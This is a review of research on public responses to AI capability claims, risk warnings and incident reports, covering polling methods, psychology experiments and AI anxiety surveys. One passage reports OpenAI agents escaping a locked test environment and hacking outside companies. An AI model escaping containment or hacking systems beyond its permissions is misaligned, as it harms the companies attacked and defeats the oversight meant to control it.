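# Public responses to communication about advanced AI capabilities and risks

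## The kinds of announcement and warning, and how responses are measured

Developers, scientists and campaigners now regularly tell the public that machines may surpass human intelligence, and some warn that such machines could endanger humanity. The best-known warnings date from 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and developers renewed them in 2026. Pollsters, psychologists and political scientists study what people believe and feel in response, which policies they favour and whether they act.

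Superintelligence means a still-hypothetical AI system that surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Definitions vary a little. In a 2014 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an intellect that far exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. The definition used by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, requires somewhat less breadth. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

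Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI kills all humans or permanently disempowers them. Surveys don't all use this definition. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked about "the end of the human race", which leaves out a future in which people survive but no longer control their own fate. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, included that future and also told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, so the two surveys' percentages cannot be compared directly. Experts disagree about the size of the risk. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, a gap that arises when a minority give very high figures. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun deny that superintelligent machines would have any inherent drive to preserve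 themselves. Many people worry more about present-day harms, which AI already causes or may soon cause, such as job loss, fraud, bias and harm to children.

### Four kinds of message

A capability claim is a statement that a system can do something. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Outsiders could in principle check such a claim today. A risk warning concerns harm that AI may cause in future, so they cannot check it yet. An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. On 21 July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. A decision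 not to release a model is more an act than an assertion, and the public has to infer from it how dangerous the model is.

One announcement can be of several kinds at once. In April 2026 Anthropic published a long technical account of a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it had decided not to make the model generally available because of the large increase in the model's capabilities. The company had also revealed that the model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Someone alarmed by this news may have been reacting to the model's skill or to the company's caution, and it would be hard to tell which from a poll taken the following week.

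Disclosure means telling the public or an authority that a capability, a risk or an incident exists, while release means letting people use the model. On 30 November 2026, for example, Anthropic published an attack on lattice-based encryption, a family of codes expected to withstand quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that Anthropic had found the attack with unreleased Claude models. Cryptographers could therefore study the attack but could not use the models to look for others. Independent researchers quoted in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) called the attack completely impractical, because it needs a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains.

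Five days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI withheld more. They disclosed in a joint statement that unreleased models had helped them find other weaknesses, in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they declined to publish their methods. An announcement can therefore disclose a finding but not the method behind it, or describe a method while the model stays unreleased.

In a staged release, a developer makes a model available to more users or in stronger versions over time. Internal deployment means that a developer uses a model inside the company, before or without releasing it publicly, and outsiders may not know about it.

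### How the warnings reached a mass audience

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not quickly agree to a pause. It listed present-day dangers, such as propaganda and lost jobs, alongside more distant ones, such as nonhuman minds that might replace people. The letter later had 31,810 signatures. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) notes that Silicon Valley did not heed the call.

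On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global ..." According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta. The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. They explained in the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted it to become common knowledge how many experts shared that concern. Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported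 in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*.

Because the warning is only one sentence long, readers don't learn how extinction would come about, how likely it is or what to do. Pollsters have since asked the public whether they agree with it, so it has served both as a warning and as a way to measure public opinion.

In 2026 developers began to ask for limits on their own work. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and the news coverage shows how a message can change before it reaches the public. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical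 and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (quoted in Fortune, 2026). ABC7 Chicago ran a CNN story about the letter under the headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). That is a stronger demand than the letter's request for the means to slow down, and a poll of people who had "heard about the letter" would mostly measure responses to the headline.

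Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed with an essay on pacing on 12 September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on 30 November Amodei asked that the government have the power to halt development of models too powerful to contain easily, and that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford but small rivals cannot.

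### Five kinds of response

"People are worried about AI" can mean at least five things, and studies that seem to conflict have often measured different ones. The table illustrates all five with an invented schoolteacher, Ruth.

| Response | A question that measures it | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the risk is real | How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction? | 30% |
| Emotion | How often did you feel anxious about AI last week? | Never |
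| Salience: how high an issue ranks among the problems that matter to a person | What is the most important problem facing the country? | The cost of housing |
| Policy support | Would you support or oppose a six-month pause on some AI development? | Support |
| Action | Have you signed a petition, given money or contacted a politician about AI? | No |

Ruth's position is coherent. She thinks the danger is large, but her rent is due every month. She can tell a pollster that she supports a pause without any effort, but acting would take an evening, and she doubts that it would help. She lacks efficacy, the belief that an action would reduce a threat and that one is able to take it.

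People can think a threat is likely without being concerned about it. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens how likely various causes were to end humanity and, separately, how concerned they were about each. 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to do so, but only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about it. For AI the two figures were nearly equal, at 44% and 46%, so an analyst who looked only at AI might have concluded that the questions were interchangeable. AI ranked fifth of nine causes by concern, but this ranking does not measure salience, because YouGov did not compare AI with prices, health care or crime.

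Agreement that something "should be a global priority" is a poor guide to salience for a similar reason, since a person can agree to that about twenty things. When YouGov's respondents read the plainest version of its question about a six-month pause, 57% supported one. That share of American citizens would be more than a hundred million people, while the letter that proposed the pause drew 31,810 signatures worldwide. The comparison is rough, because most supporters had probably never seen the letter, but it gives some idea of how far stated support can exceed action.

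### What each method can establish

An opinion poll estimates how many people in a population would give a certain answer at a certain time. YouGov selected its 1,000 respondents from a panel of volunteers to resemble the citizen population, then weighted their answers by factors such as age, education and past vote. The margin of error, about 3 percentage points, accounts for chance variation in who was sampled but not for how the question affected the answers.

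The answer options in a poll can change its result even when people's opinions are the same and the pollsters count correctly. Suppose that among 100 people, 30 worry that AI could end humanity, 30 do not, and 40 have never thought about it. One pollster offers only "worried" and "not worried". Of the 40, 25 pick "worried", so the pollster reports that 55% are worried. A second pollster adds the option "I have not thought about it". Now 30 of the 40 choose that option and six of the remaining ten pick "worried", so the second pollster reports 36%.

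Naming a specific danger can also affect how much concern people report. In YouGov's poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, compared with 46% for AI and 66% for nuclear weapons, even though the general danger includes the specific ones. YouGov took this as a sign that people express more concern when a question supplies a cause.

Wording does not always have a large effect. YouGov randomly gave respondents one of three questions about a pause. The first gave no arguments, the second cited the technology leaders' fears, and the third added the critics' reply. Support was 57%, 61% and 60%, respectively. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. The results are evidence against a large effect, but with only about 330 people per version, chance alone could produce a seven-point gap, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

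Pollsters can track change by repeating a question to fresh samples over months or years, provided that they keep everything else the same. YouGov found 69% support for a pause in a poll of 20,810 adults, then 61% within weeks using the same wording. The eight-point difference is hard to interpret because the second poll sampled only citizens, asked the questions in a different order, and took place when the news about the letter was no longer fresh. Even a trend from comparable polls shows only that opinion moved, not why, since many things happen between one poll and the next.

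To measure the effect of a message, researchers run a survey experiment, in which they randomly assign respondents to read different texts and then compare their answers. Suppose 2,000 people take part, and half are randomly assigned an article on extinction risk and half an article on gardening. All then estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction. The gardening group averages 20% and the other group 26%. The article is the likely cause of the difference, because random assignment spreads worriers, optimists and engineers about evenly over both groups. If people had chosen their own article, the worried ones might have picked the one on extinction, and researchers couldn't tell whether the article had raised their estimates.

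The effect here is 6 percentage points. Researchers often also divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread, so that they can compare studies that use different scales:

effect size = (26 − 20) / 30 = 0.2

An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small by a common convention. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the 6-point difference is about 2.6 points either way, so the effect is probably real. The same design can test framing, which means presenting the same subject so that one aspect stands out. For example, one group might read about AI as a threat to jobs and the other about AI as a threat to survival. The experiment cannot show whether anyone would have read the article at home, and it can show whether the difference lasts a month only if the researchers survey the participants again.

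In a before-and-after survey, everyone receives the message, and researchers compare each person's answers from the two occasions. Kestin and Soares did this at a public talk at Harvard in March 2026, where Soares argued that superintelligence threatens human survival. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of extinction risk rose by about six points. This is weaker evidence than a six-point difference in the invented experiment would be, because the survey had no comparison group of people who missed the talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that listeners may have felt social pressure to report higher figures, and that people who choose to attend such an event are not typical. Forty others answered only the first survey, and if people the talk didn't persuade were more likely to skip the second, the average overstates the change.

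A forced-choice message test quickly compares many messages. Respondents see two at a time and pick one, for instance the one that would make them more likely to act, and researchers use these choices to rank the whole set. But respondents have to pick one even when neither message persuades them, so the top-ranked message may still persuade nobody. Respondents are also predicting their own behaviour, which people do imperfectly. Researchers have to test the winning message against a neutral text in a survey experiment to learn whether it changes minds, and to learn whether it changes behaviour, they have to give respondents a real chance to act, such as by signing a petition or giving away money, and count how many do.

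## How news of capable machines changes ideas of what is human

The British mathematician Alan Turing expected people to resist the idea of thinking machines partly because they disliked it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called this the "Heads in the Sand" objection, the view that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we had better believe they can't exist. He admitted that people seldom put it so openly, but thought it affected most of those who considered the question. He wrote that people like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would like it best if humans were necessarily superior, because then they could never lose their position. Turing did not think the objection substantial enough to need a refutation, and thought consolation would be more appropriate.

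Turing's reply is hard to fault logically, since a conclusion can be both dreadful and true. But the objection also contains a testable psychological claim, that people feel that capable machines threaten human specialness and adjust their beliefs to protect it. Turing guessed that intellectual people would do this most, because they value the power of thinking more highly than others do and are more inclined to base human superiority on it.

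Elsewhere in the paper he described one form the adjustment might take, in which some critics grant that machines can do everything mentioned so far but name some X that no machine will ever do. His examples of X included having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love, learning from experience and using words properly. He thought people mostly reached these claims by generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and built for narrow purposes. He noticed that explaining how a machine might do X seldom helped, because listeners then found the method "really rather base".

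### The AI Effect

Some seventy years later, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists at Stanford University, ran experiments on this kind of retreat. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they became curious when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo was beating the world's best players of the board game Go. People who discussed the news often seemed defensive and kept bringing up what AI could not yet do. Monin heard them dismiss each new advance as mimicry and pattern matching, which is close to what Turing had heard.

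Santoro and Monin started from social identity theory, which holds that people define themselves as members of a group and in contrast to other groups. If AI now serves as one of those other groups, and it matches people at reasoning, people might change their criteria for being human. Santoro and Monin expected them to give more weight to the traits that AI lacks and less to the traits that it has.

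They drew up a list of 20 human attributes. They considered ten to be shared with AI: doing computations, using language, implementing rules, forecasting the future, using logic, communicating, recognising faces, remembering things, sensing temperatures and detecting sounds. They considered the other ten distinctive of humans: having culture, holding beliefs, having a sense of humour, being moral, being spiritual, having desires, feeling happy, feeling love, having a personality and having relationships. Humour, morality and love had also been on Turing's list of things machines supposedly could not do, as had the use of words, which was now classed as shared with AI.

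Santoro and Monin then checked this division by asking 200 people to rate how capable humans and AI were of each attribute. The respondents rated humans as more capable on all 20, which must include doing computations. The gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones, so the division matched what people believed about AI at the time.

In the main experiment, half of about 800 people read "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other half read an article about the remarkable attributes of trees. All then rated how essential 20 attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI rated distinctively human attributes, such as personality, morality and relationships, as more essential than the tree readers did. Santoro and Monin named this the AI Effect.

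In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin report that, contrary to their second prediction, participants who read about AI did not rate the traits humans share with it as any less essential. Suppose a reader would rate both logic and love 6 on a seven-point scale after an article on trees, but would rate love 6.3 and logic still 6 after the article on AI. Logic would then matter less to her relative to love, even though its rating hadn't changed. Had Santoro and Monin asked people to rank the attributes, any rise for love would have pushed another attribute down, and the result might have looked like the devaluation they expected.

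Monin calls the shift a "bump", and the study was large enough to detect quite a small one. With about 400 people in each group, a difference of roughly 0.14 standard deviations is enough to be statistically significant by the usual standard. A significant result here means that the article moved the ratings, not that it fundamentally changed anyone's view of human nature.

The full set of five studies, published in 2023, had 5,111 participants. Santoro and Monin used the later studies to test two rival explanations. One was that people give more weight to human feelings whenever they think of any non-human thing in human terms. The other was that participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. The final study dropped the article and merely mentioned that AI was advancing. According to Monin, the increase appeared every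 time. The repetition makes a fluke unlikely, but it doesn't show which aspect of AI causes the increase, because an article on AI progress differs from one on trees in several ways at once. Its subject is new, is improving quickly and may take the reader's job.

The studies also date from the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar. Santoro and Monin ask in their essay whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened by AI's advances. Monin guessed in 2023 that the effect was growing outside the laboratory because news of AI had become constant, but it seems about as plausible that people have got used to such news. Anyone repeating the experiment in 2026 would first have to sort the attributes again into distinctively human and shared ones, since people who chat with a program that jokes and has a consistent manner may no longer think of humour and personality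 as belonging only to people. In that case, people might put even more weight on the traits that remained distinctive, or they might stop caring about the distinction.

Simmons raises the possibility that teachers and carers will gain pay and respect as people come to value warmth over calculation, and Monin calls this "a possible implication". The data are far from showing this. Participants rated words on a list, and a person can rate relationships as very essential to being human without paying a carer more.

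### Essential but no longer unique

Another experiment seems at first to contradict the AI Effect. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked participants to rate two aspects of their own minds that psychologists often separate: agency, the ability to do things, and experience, the ability to feel. Participants also rated how unique each was to humans. After seeing responses from a language model, they rated their own minds higher than before but considered both agency and experience less unique to humans.

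*Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, a summary by the developmental psychologist pilyoung, describes a small online study in which 133 people, with an average age of 40, read scenarios where ChatGPT answered difficult questions. Although answering a hard question displays no feelings, participants also came to doubt that feeling is unique to humans. pilyoung suggests that a protective mechanism lets people play down ChatGPT's abilities when they compare it with themselves, but not when they compare it with humanity in general. That may be right, but people who answer the same questions twice within minutes can also change their answers for other reasons, such as having just started to think about their own minds. Jacobs's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, describes the same pattern, but it appears to report the same study and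 so adds no independent confirmation.

The conflict with Santoro and Monin is mostly a matter of wording. They asked what is essential to being human, while Jacobs and his colleagues asked what is unique to humans. A trait can be one without the other, as with breathing, which is essential to humans but shared with other animals. A reader of AI news could therefore decide that feelings matter more to being human while becoming less sure that only humans have them.

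### When people start to look like machines

*AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) examined how people regard one another, which neither of those experiments did, and its results are less comfortable. Kim and McGill proposed that when a machine seems to have feelings, people see it as closer to human, though they still credit it with less of a mind than a person has. If they then judge machines and people as more alike, they credit machines with more of a mind and people with less.

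In Kim and McGill's first study, 195 people watched a short clip of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing to music or doing parkour (running and vaulting over obstacles). All read the same description of it as a search-and-rescue machine. Those who saw it dance attributed more mind to it (3.29 against 2.81 on a seven-point scale). They were also more willing to support harsh treatment of workers: replacing factory meals with shakes, housing staff in tiny capsule rooms and tracking warehouse workers' movements with a wristband. Their average support was 3.04, against 2.64 in the parkour group, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations, though the difference for the wristband alone could have been due to chance. A supplementary study, which described a smart exercise mirror as either encouraging or accurate, gave a similar result.

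In another study, participants dehumanized people more after reading about a program with emotional ability. The 651 participants each read about one of three fictitious medical services: a therapy program that responds to subtle emotions, a diagnostic program that produces intricate analyses, or a plain program that summarises questionnaires. They then rated people in general on a dehumanization scale, with items such as whether a person would be "mechanical and cold, like a robot". The average rating was 3.12 after the therapy program, 2.92 after the diagnostic program and 2.86 after the questionnaire program. The last two did not differ reliably, so analytical ability at the level described did not lower participants' view of people.

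The study closest to an ordinary news story used a made-up article about progress in AI. For some of the 280 participants, the article ended by describing machines that recognise emotions and respond with empathy. For the rest, it ended by describing how poorly machines do this. Everyone then rated AI and a random stranger on a slider from 0, an object with no intelligence, to 100, a fully mature human. Participants who read about empathetic machines put AI at 41 and the stranger at 78, while the others put AI at 27 and the stranger at 83. The gap was 20 points smaller in the first group, at 37 rather than 57. About 14 of those 20 points came from higher ratings of AI, and the rest came from lower ratings of the stranger.

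Kim and McGill also had these participants read an account of dehumanizing conditions in Amazon's warehouses, then let them enter a real draw for a $25 gift card from either Amazon or Costco. Amazon was chosen by 65% of those who had earlier read an article praising AI's emotional abilities, against 52% of those who had read one criticizing them. Kim and McGill take this to mean that the first group was less bothered by the workers' treatment. But the favorable article about AI may instead have made people warmer towards a technology company. Some of the difference may also come from the critical article raising people's opinion of humans.

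Kim and McGill preregistered all the studies, which makes it harder to select flattering results. Still, several of the key differences only just reached statistical significance. Average dehumanization scores also stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every condition, so participants came to think a little less of people but did not see them as robots.

### Contrast and assimilation

An example can move a judgement towards itself, which psychologists call assimilation, or away from itself, which they call contrast. Kim and McGill cite an experiment showing assimilation, in which people trusted politicians in general less after thinking about one involved in a scandal. According to the inclusion/exclusion model, when an example seems typical and moderate, people include it in their picture of the category, which produces assimilation. When it seems atypical or extreme, they exclude it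 and use it as a standard of comparison, which produces contrast.

Kim and McGill tested this with 451 people and the same two clips of Atlas. Half the participants also read that the robot had infrared, ultraviolet, X-ray and thermal vision. The table shows how much participants dehumanized people in general, on average, on the seven-point scale. Higher scores mean they saw less humanity in others.

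| Description of the robot | Robot dancing | Robot doing parkour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search-and-rescue abilities | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| The same, plus superhuman vision | 2.83 | 3.16 |

When the robot had ordinary abilities, participants who watched it dance again saw less humanity in people than those who watched the parkour. When it had superhuman vision, those who watched it dance saw more. Kim and McGill conclude that the extra ability clearly separated machines from humans. They advise companies that sell emotionally capable products to emphasize what the products can do that people cannot.

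The result also counts against the idea that people look worse simply by comparison with a superior machine. If so, the robot with superhuman vision should have lowered participants' view of people further, but it did the opposite. The result also held when Kim and McGill controlled for how threatened participants said they felt by the robot. Researchers who study dread itself use anxiety scales or ask whether people are avoiding thoughts of death.

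Superintelligence is about as extreme an example of a capable machine as one could invent, but news of it may not simply make people value humanity more. People lose nothing when a robot has X-ray vision, because they don't think of X-ray vision as part of being human, as they do intelligence. The theory also implies that contrast with a superior example lowers people's opinion of themselves on the trait in question. In another experiment that Kim and McGill cite, people who compared themselves with the basketball player Michael Jordan rated themselves as less athletic afterwards, while those who compared themselves with the racing driver Niki Lauda rated themselves as more athletic. A superintelligent machine might therefore lead people to think less of human thinking while valuing human warmth more.

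One experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would describe the same empathic AI system to two groups, as intelligent as an ordinary person for one and far more intelligent than any human for the other, while a third group read about something else. Participants would rate the intelligence and the warmth of people in general separately, and would also rate how similar the system seemed to a person. If people exclude the superintelligent system from the human category, they should rate it as less similar and see more warmth in people than the third group does. If its empathy keeps it in the category, they should see less warmth in people than the third group does. If people are reacting to being outclassed, ratings of human intelligence should be lowest among those who read about the superintelligent system, regardless of how they rate warmth. Santoro and Monin's question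 about what is essential to being human could come at the end, because it measures something different from these ratings, and a person can believe that love is the core of being human and still think that the average stranger has little of it.

For now, the difference matters most for how developers describe their products. Companies that advertise a chatbot's warmth send the kind of message that lowered people's standing in Kim and McGill's studies. Scientists' warnings about machines far beyond human ability are a different kind of message, and their effect on this measure is still unknown.

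### Longer exposure

All participants in these experiments read a text or watched a clip and answered within minutes, and many were recruited from Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys. Years of using AI might have a different effect. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) argues that because language models can speak like humans, people who talk with them may come to believe that humans think like the models. He regards this belief as a bias. It would be a deeper kind of assimilation, because it concerns how people think the mind works and not only how much of a mind they attribute to others. But Capraro does not measure how many people hold this belief.

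*AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* reports that people with more experience of AI identified more strongly with humankind, even after allowing for age, education and how threatening they found AI. The researchers suggest that experience makes people readier to see AI as an out-group, which fits Santoro and Monin's starting point. However, exposure to AI, which was measured separately, was associated with weaker identification. The link with experience was also much stronger among Western participants (a correlation of 0.71) than among Eastern ones (0.36). These correlations can't show that either experience or exposure causes the differences. Using AI may draw people together while merely being surrounded by it does not, but it may also be that people who already feel close to humankind simply answer such questions more warmly.

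### Players beaten at their own game

The participants in these studies had little at stake, whereas professional Go players had devoted themselves since childhood to a skill at which a program then surpassed them. Their remarks show how some people explain their own reactions, but not how common those reactions are.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players of his generation, at Go by four games to one. When Lee retired in November 2019, he told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was an entity that could not be defeated. His reason was about rank, and someone can lose the desire to compete for second place while still thinking reasoning is as essential to humanity as ever. Lee was also 36, which is late in a career at the top of Go. Many other professionals kept playing, and they did not have to explain their decision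 to reporters.

Ke Jie of China, then ranked first in the world, lost all three games to a stronger version of AlphaGo in May 2017. He said afterwards that it had still played quite like a human the year before, but had now become like a god of Go. The change he described is very nearly the move from a moderate example to an extreme one.

Researchers could easily test Turing's guess that intellectual people feel the threat most by giving Santoro and Monin's two articles to several hundred mathematicians and several hundred nurses. If he was right, the article on AI should change the mathematicians' ratings more than the nurses'.

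## Fear, anxiety and disbelief at the prospect of superintelligence

In Turing's "Heads in the Sand" objection, people refuse to believe in thinking machines because they dread them. Psychologists have studied the dread more than the disbelief, mostly with questionnaires. Their results range from near-universal anxiety to general calm, and much of that variation probably comes from differences in what the questionnaires asked.

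### How many people are afraid

The most alarming figures come from Saudi Arabia. In *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) reported that 96% of 300 respondents were anxious about death in connection with AI, and 92.7% about life having no meaning. They recruited adults through social media in the second half of 2023 and excluded anyone with a diagnosed mental disorder. They used a general 13-item questionnaire on existential anxiety (distress about matters such as death, fate and guilt), changing it only by adding "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each statement.

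These percentages provide very little information about AI. One statement was "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety", and someone who has feared death since childhood would agree with it whatever words came first. Alkhalifah and colleagues had no comparison group that answered the questionnaire without the added words, which would have shown how much AI contributed. Nearly half their respondents (47.7%) were unaware of recent developments such as ChatGPT. In the published answers, 82% said no to "I know life has meaning", which is hard to believe of any general population and suggests that the wording confused people.

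For *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (2025), Uğur and Dursun surveyed 1,151 adults, online and on paper, between July and October 2024. Respondents rated 63 statements adapted from older scales from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and a statistical analysis grouped the statements into nine dimensions. General anxiety about AI averaged 3.70 and fear of losing jobs to it averaged 2.88. Two of the dimensions, willingness to learn about AI and confidence with technology, are not anxieties, and willingness to learn had the highest average of the nine, at 4.03.

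The dimension closest to superintelligence is "cybernetic revolt", the fear that machines will act on their own or dominate people. It averaged 3.03, very close to the midpoint, but answers varied more than on any other dimension, so many people must have been well above or below it. One of its three statements was "AI may one day act against human control". People can agree with that as a prediction without being afraid, so the score mixes belief with fear.

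People who used AI had somewhat more general anxiety about it than those who did not, while age made no reliable difference. Because everyone answered only once, the survey cannot show whether using AI makes people anxious or anxious people are more inclined to try it. Confident people were less anxious, and Uğur and Dursun recommend teaching people about AI and building their confidence to reduce anxiety. That may work, but the survey did not test whether raising people's confidence makes them less anxious.

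Many studies of "AI anxiety" barely touch on superintelligence. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, for instance, used a 21-item scale whose sample statements concern learning to use AI, losing jobs, becoming dependent and finding humanoid machines scary. *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) more directly measured fear of the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. Among 159 Americans, this fear averaged 3.38 out of 5, and women were more afraid than men. The same people viewed AI favourably on the whole, and the correlation between fear of the singularity and attitudes to AI was modest (−0.30), so people can evidently like today's AI and still fear what it might become.

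For *P(doom) versus AI optimism* (2025), Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 US residents in June 2023, shortly after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI. According to Hedrih's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (2026), most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Lonelier and more neurotic participants viewed AI's impact less favourably, while those who were sociable, agreeable or familiar with technology viewed it more favourably.

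Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned some participants to chat with ChatGPT, Replika or Anima for at least ten minutes before the survey. This design can support causal claims about the chat but not about personality, because researchers can't randomly assign traits such as loneliness. The results on loneliness could mean that lonely people find AI more threatening, or that they are more pessimistic in general.

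The gap between Guingrich and Graziano's results and those of Coelho and colleagues may not reflect any real difference in fear. Both teams recruited through Prolific, but a sample statement from Coelho and colleagues is about concern that AI will surpass human intelligence and become uncontrollable, which is milder than the idea of AI taking over the world. Neither sample is a substitute for a national poll.

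### Expecting the end of the world anyway

Many people who hear warnings that AI may end the world already expect the world to end. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (2026), Matthew Billet and colleagues ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then surveyed 1,409 American Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. Nearly a third of those surveyed believed that the world would end in their lifetime.

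Billet and colleagues measured five aspects of people's beliefs about the end of the world: how near it is, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine force will cause it, how much personal control one has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk, chosen at random. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards*, reports that the technological risks included unregulated AI. With five groups, only about 280 people would have read about technological risks.

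People who thought the end of the world was near, or that humans would cause it, judged the risks more severe. Those who thought it was near were also more willing to support extreme action, such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget on the problem. This counts against the common assumption that people who expect doom give up. Those who expected God to bring about the end were less willing to support extreme action. People who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated the risks more but also supported extreme action more, a result that puzzled Billet and colleagues.

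Beliefs about the apocalypse still predicted responses after Billet and colleagues controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. But the study randomly assigned only the risks, so it doesn't show that changing these beliefs would change which policies people support. It does suggest that people could interpret the same sentence about extinction differently, some as a problem for governments and others as a prophecy coming true.

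### Avoiding thoughts of death

Extinction ranked last among the themes in a message test reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). The paper offers three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public. The first comes from terror management theory, which social psychologists developed in the 1980s. It holds that people cope with knowing they will die by feeling part of something that lasts, such as a religion or a nation. Reminders of death should therefore make them defend their worldview more strongly.

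In an early experiment from 1989, American judges set bail in an invented case of a woman accused of prostitution. Those who had first written about their own death set an average of $455, compared with $50 for the others. Trippenbach and colleagues cite this research to explain why people minimise, avoid or reject information about death. But the judges were treating someone accused of breaking a moral rule more harshly, which is different from refusing to believe a forecast. The wider theory is also disputed. *Many Labs 4*, a replication by many laboratories, found no effect of thinking about death on how people defended their worldview, although some supporters of the theory contest the analysis.

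In two studies reported in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016), people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant to an article predicting the end of humanity than people without that belief. In three more studies, thoughts of symbolic immortality (living on through one's descendants, work or culture) made soul believers more resistant to scientific evidence predicting humanity's end. These results make sense if people reject such predictions partly to protect themselves, since a soul could survive human extinction but a family line or a body of work could not.

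None of the five studies concerned AI, and the first two compared people who may have differed in more than their beliefs about the soul. If the theory is right, many religious listeners would find it easier than atheists to accept that humanity could end, but accepting this is different from wanting to prevent it. Billet and colleagues found that people who expect God to bring about the end are less inclined to support measures against global risks.

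### Underestimating growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by repeated multiplication. Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and this task length doubles every four months. After the first four months, the length has grown by one hour, so someone who assumes linear growth expects it to grow by another hour every four months.

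| Time from the start | Straight-line guess | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 year | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| 2 years | 7 hours | 64 hours |
| 3 years | 10 hours | 512 hours |

After three years, the guess is a long working day, but doubling gives about three months of full-time work. Someone who makes this mistake will think that a forecast of superintelligence within a few years is absurd, even if they accept every measurement it is based on.

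There is good evidence that people underestimate exponential growth. In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 148 over five years and asked them to predict its value five years later. At the same rate it would pass 20,000, but most answers were far too low. In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, Lammers and colleagues found that correcting this mistake increased Americans' support for social distancing. Schonger and Sele reported that people erred less when they were told how long infections took to double than when they were told the growth rate.

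Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this also applies to AI, but they did not test it. Epidemiologists knew why infections were doubling and could say roughly when that would stop, but nobody knows how long AI progress will continue at its current rate. A person who expects it to slow down may still understand exponential growth well.

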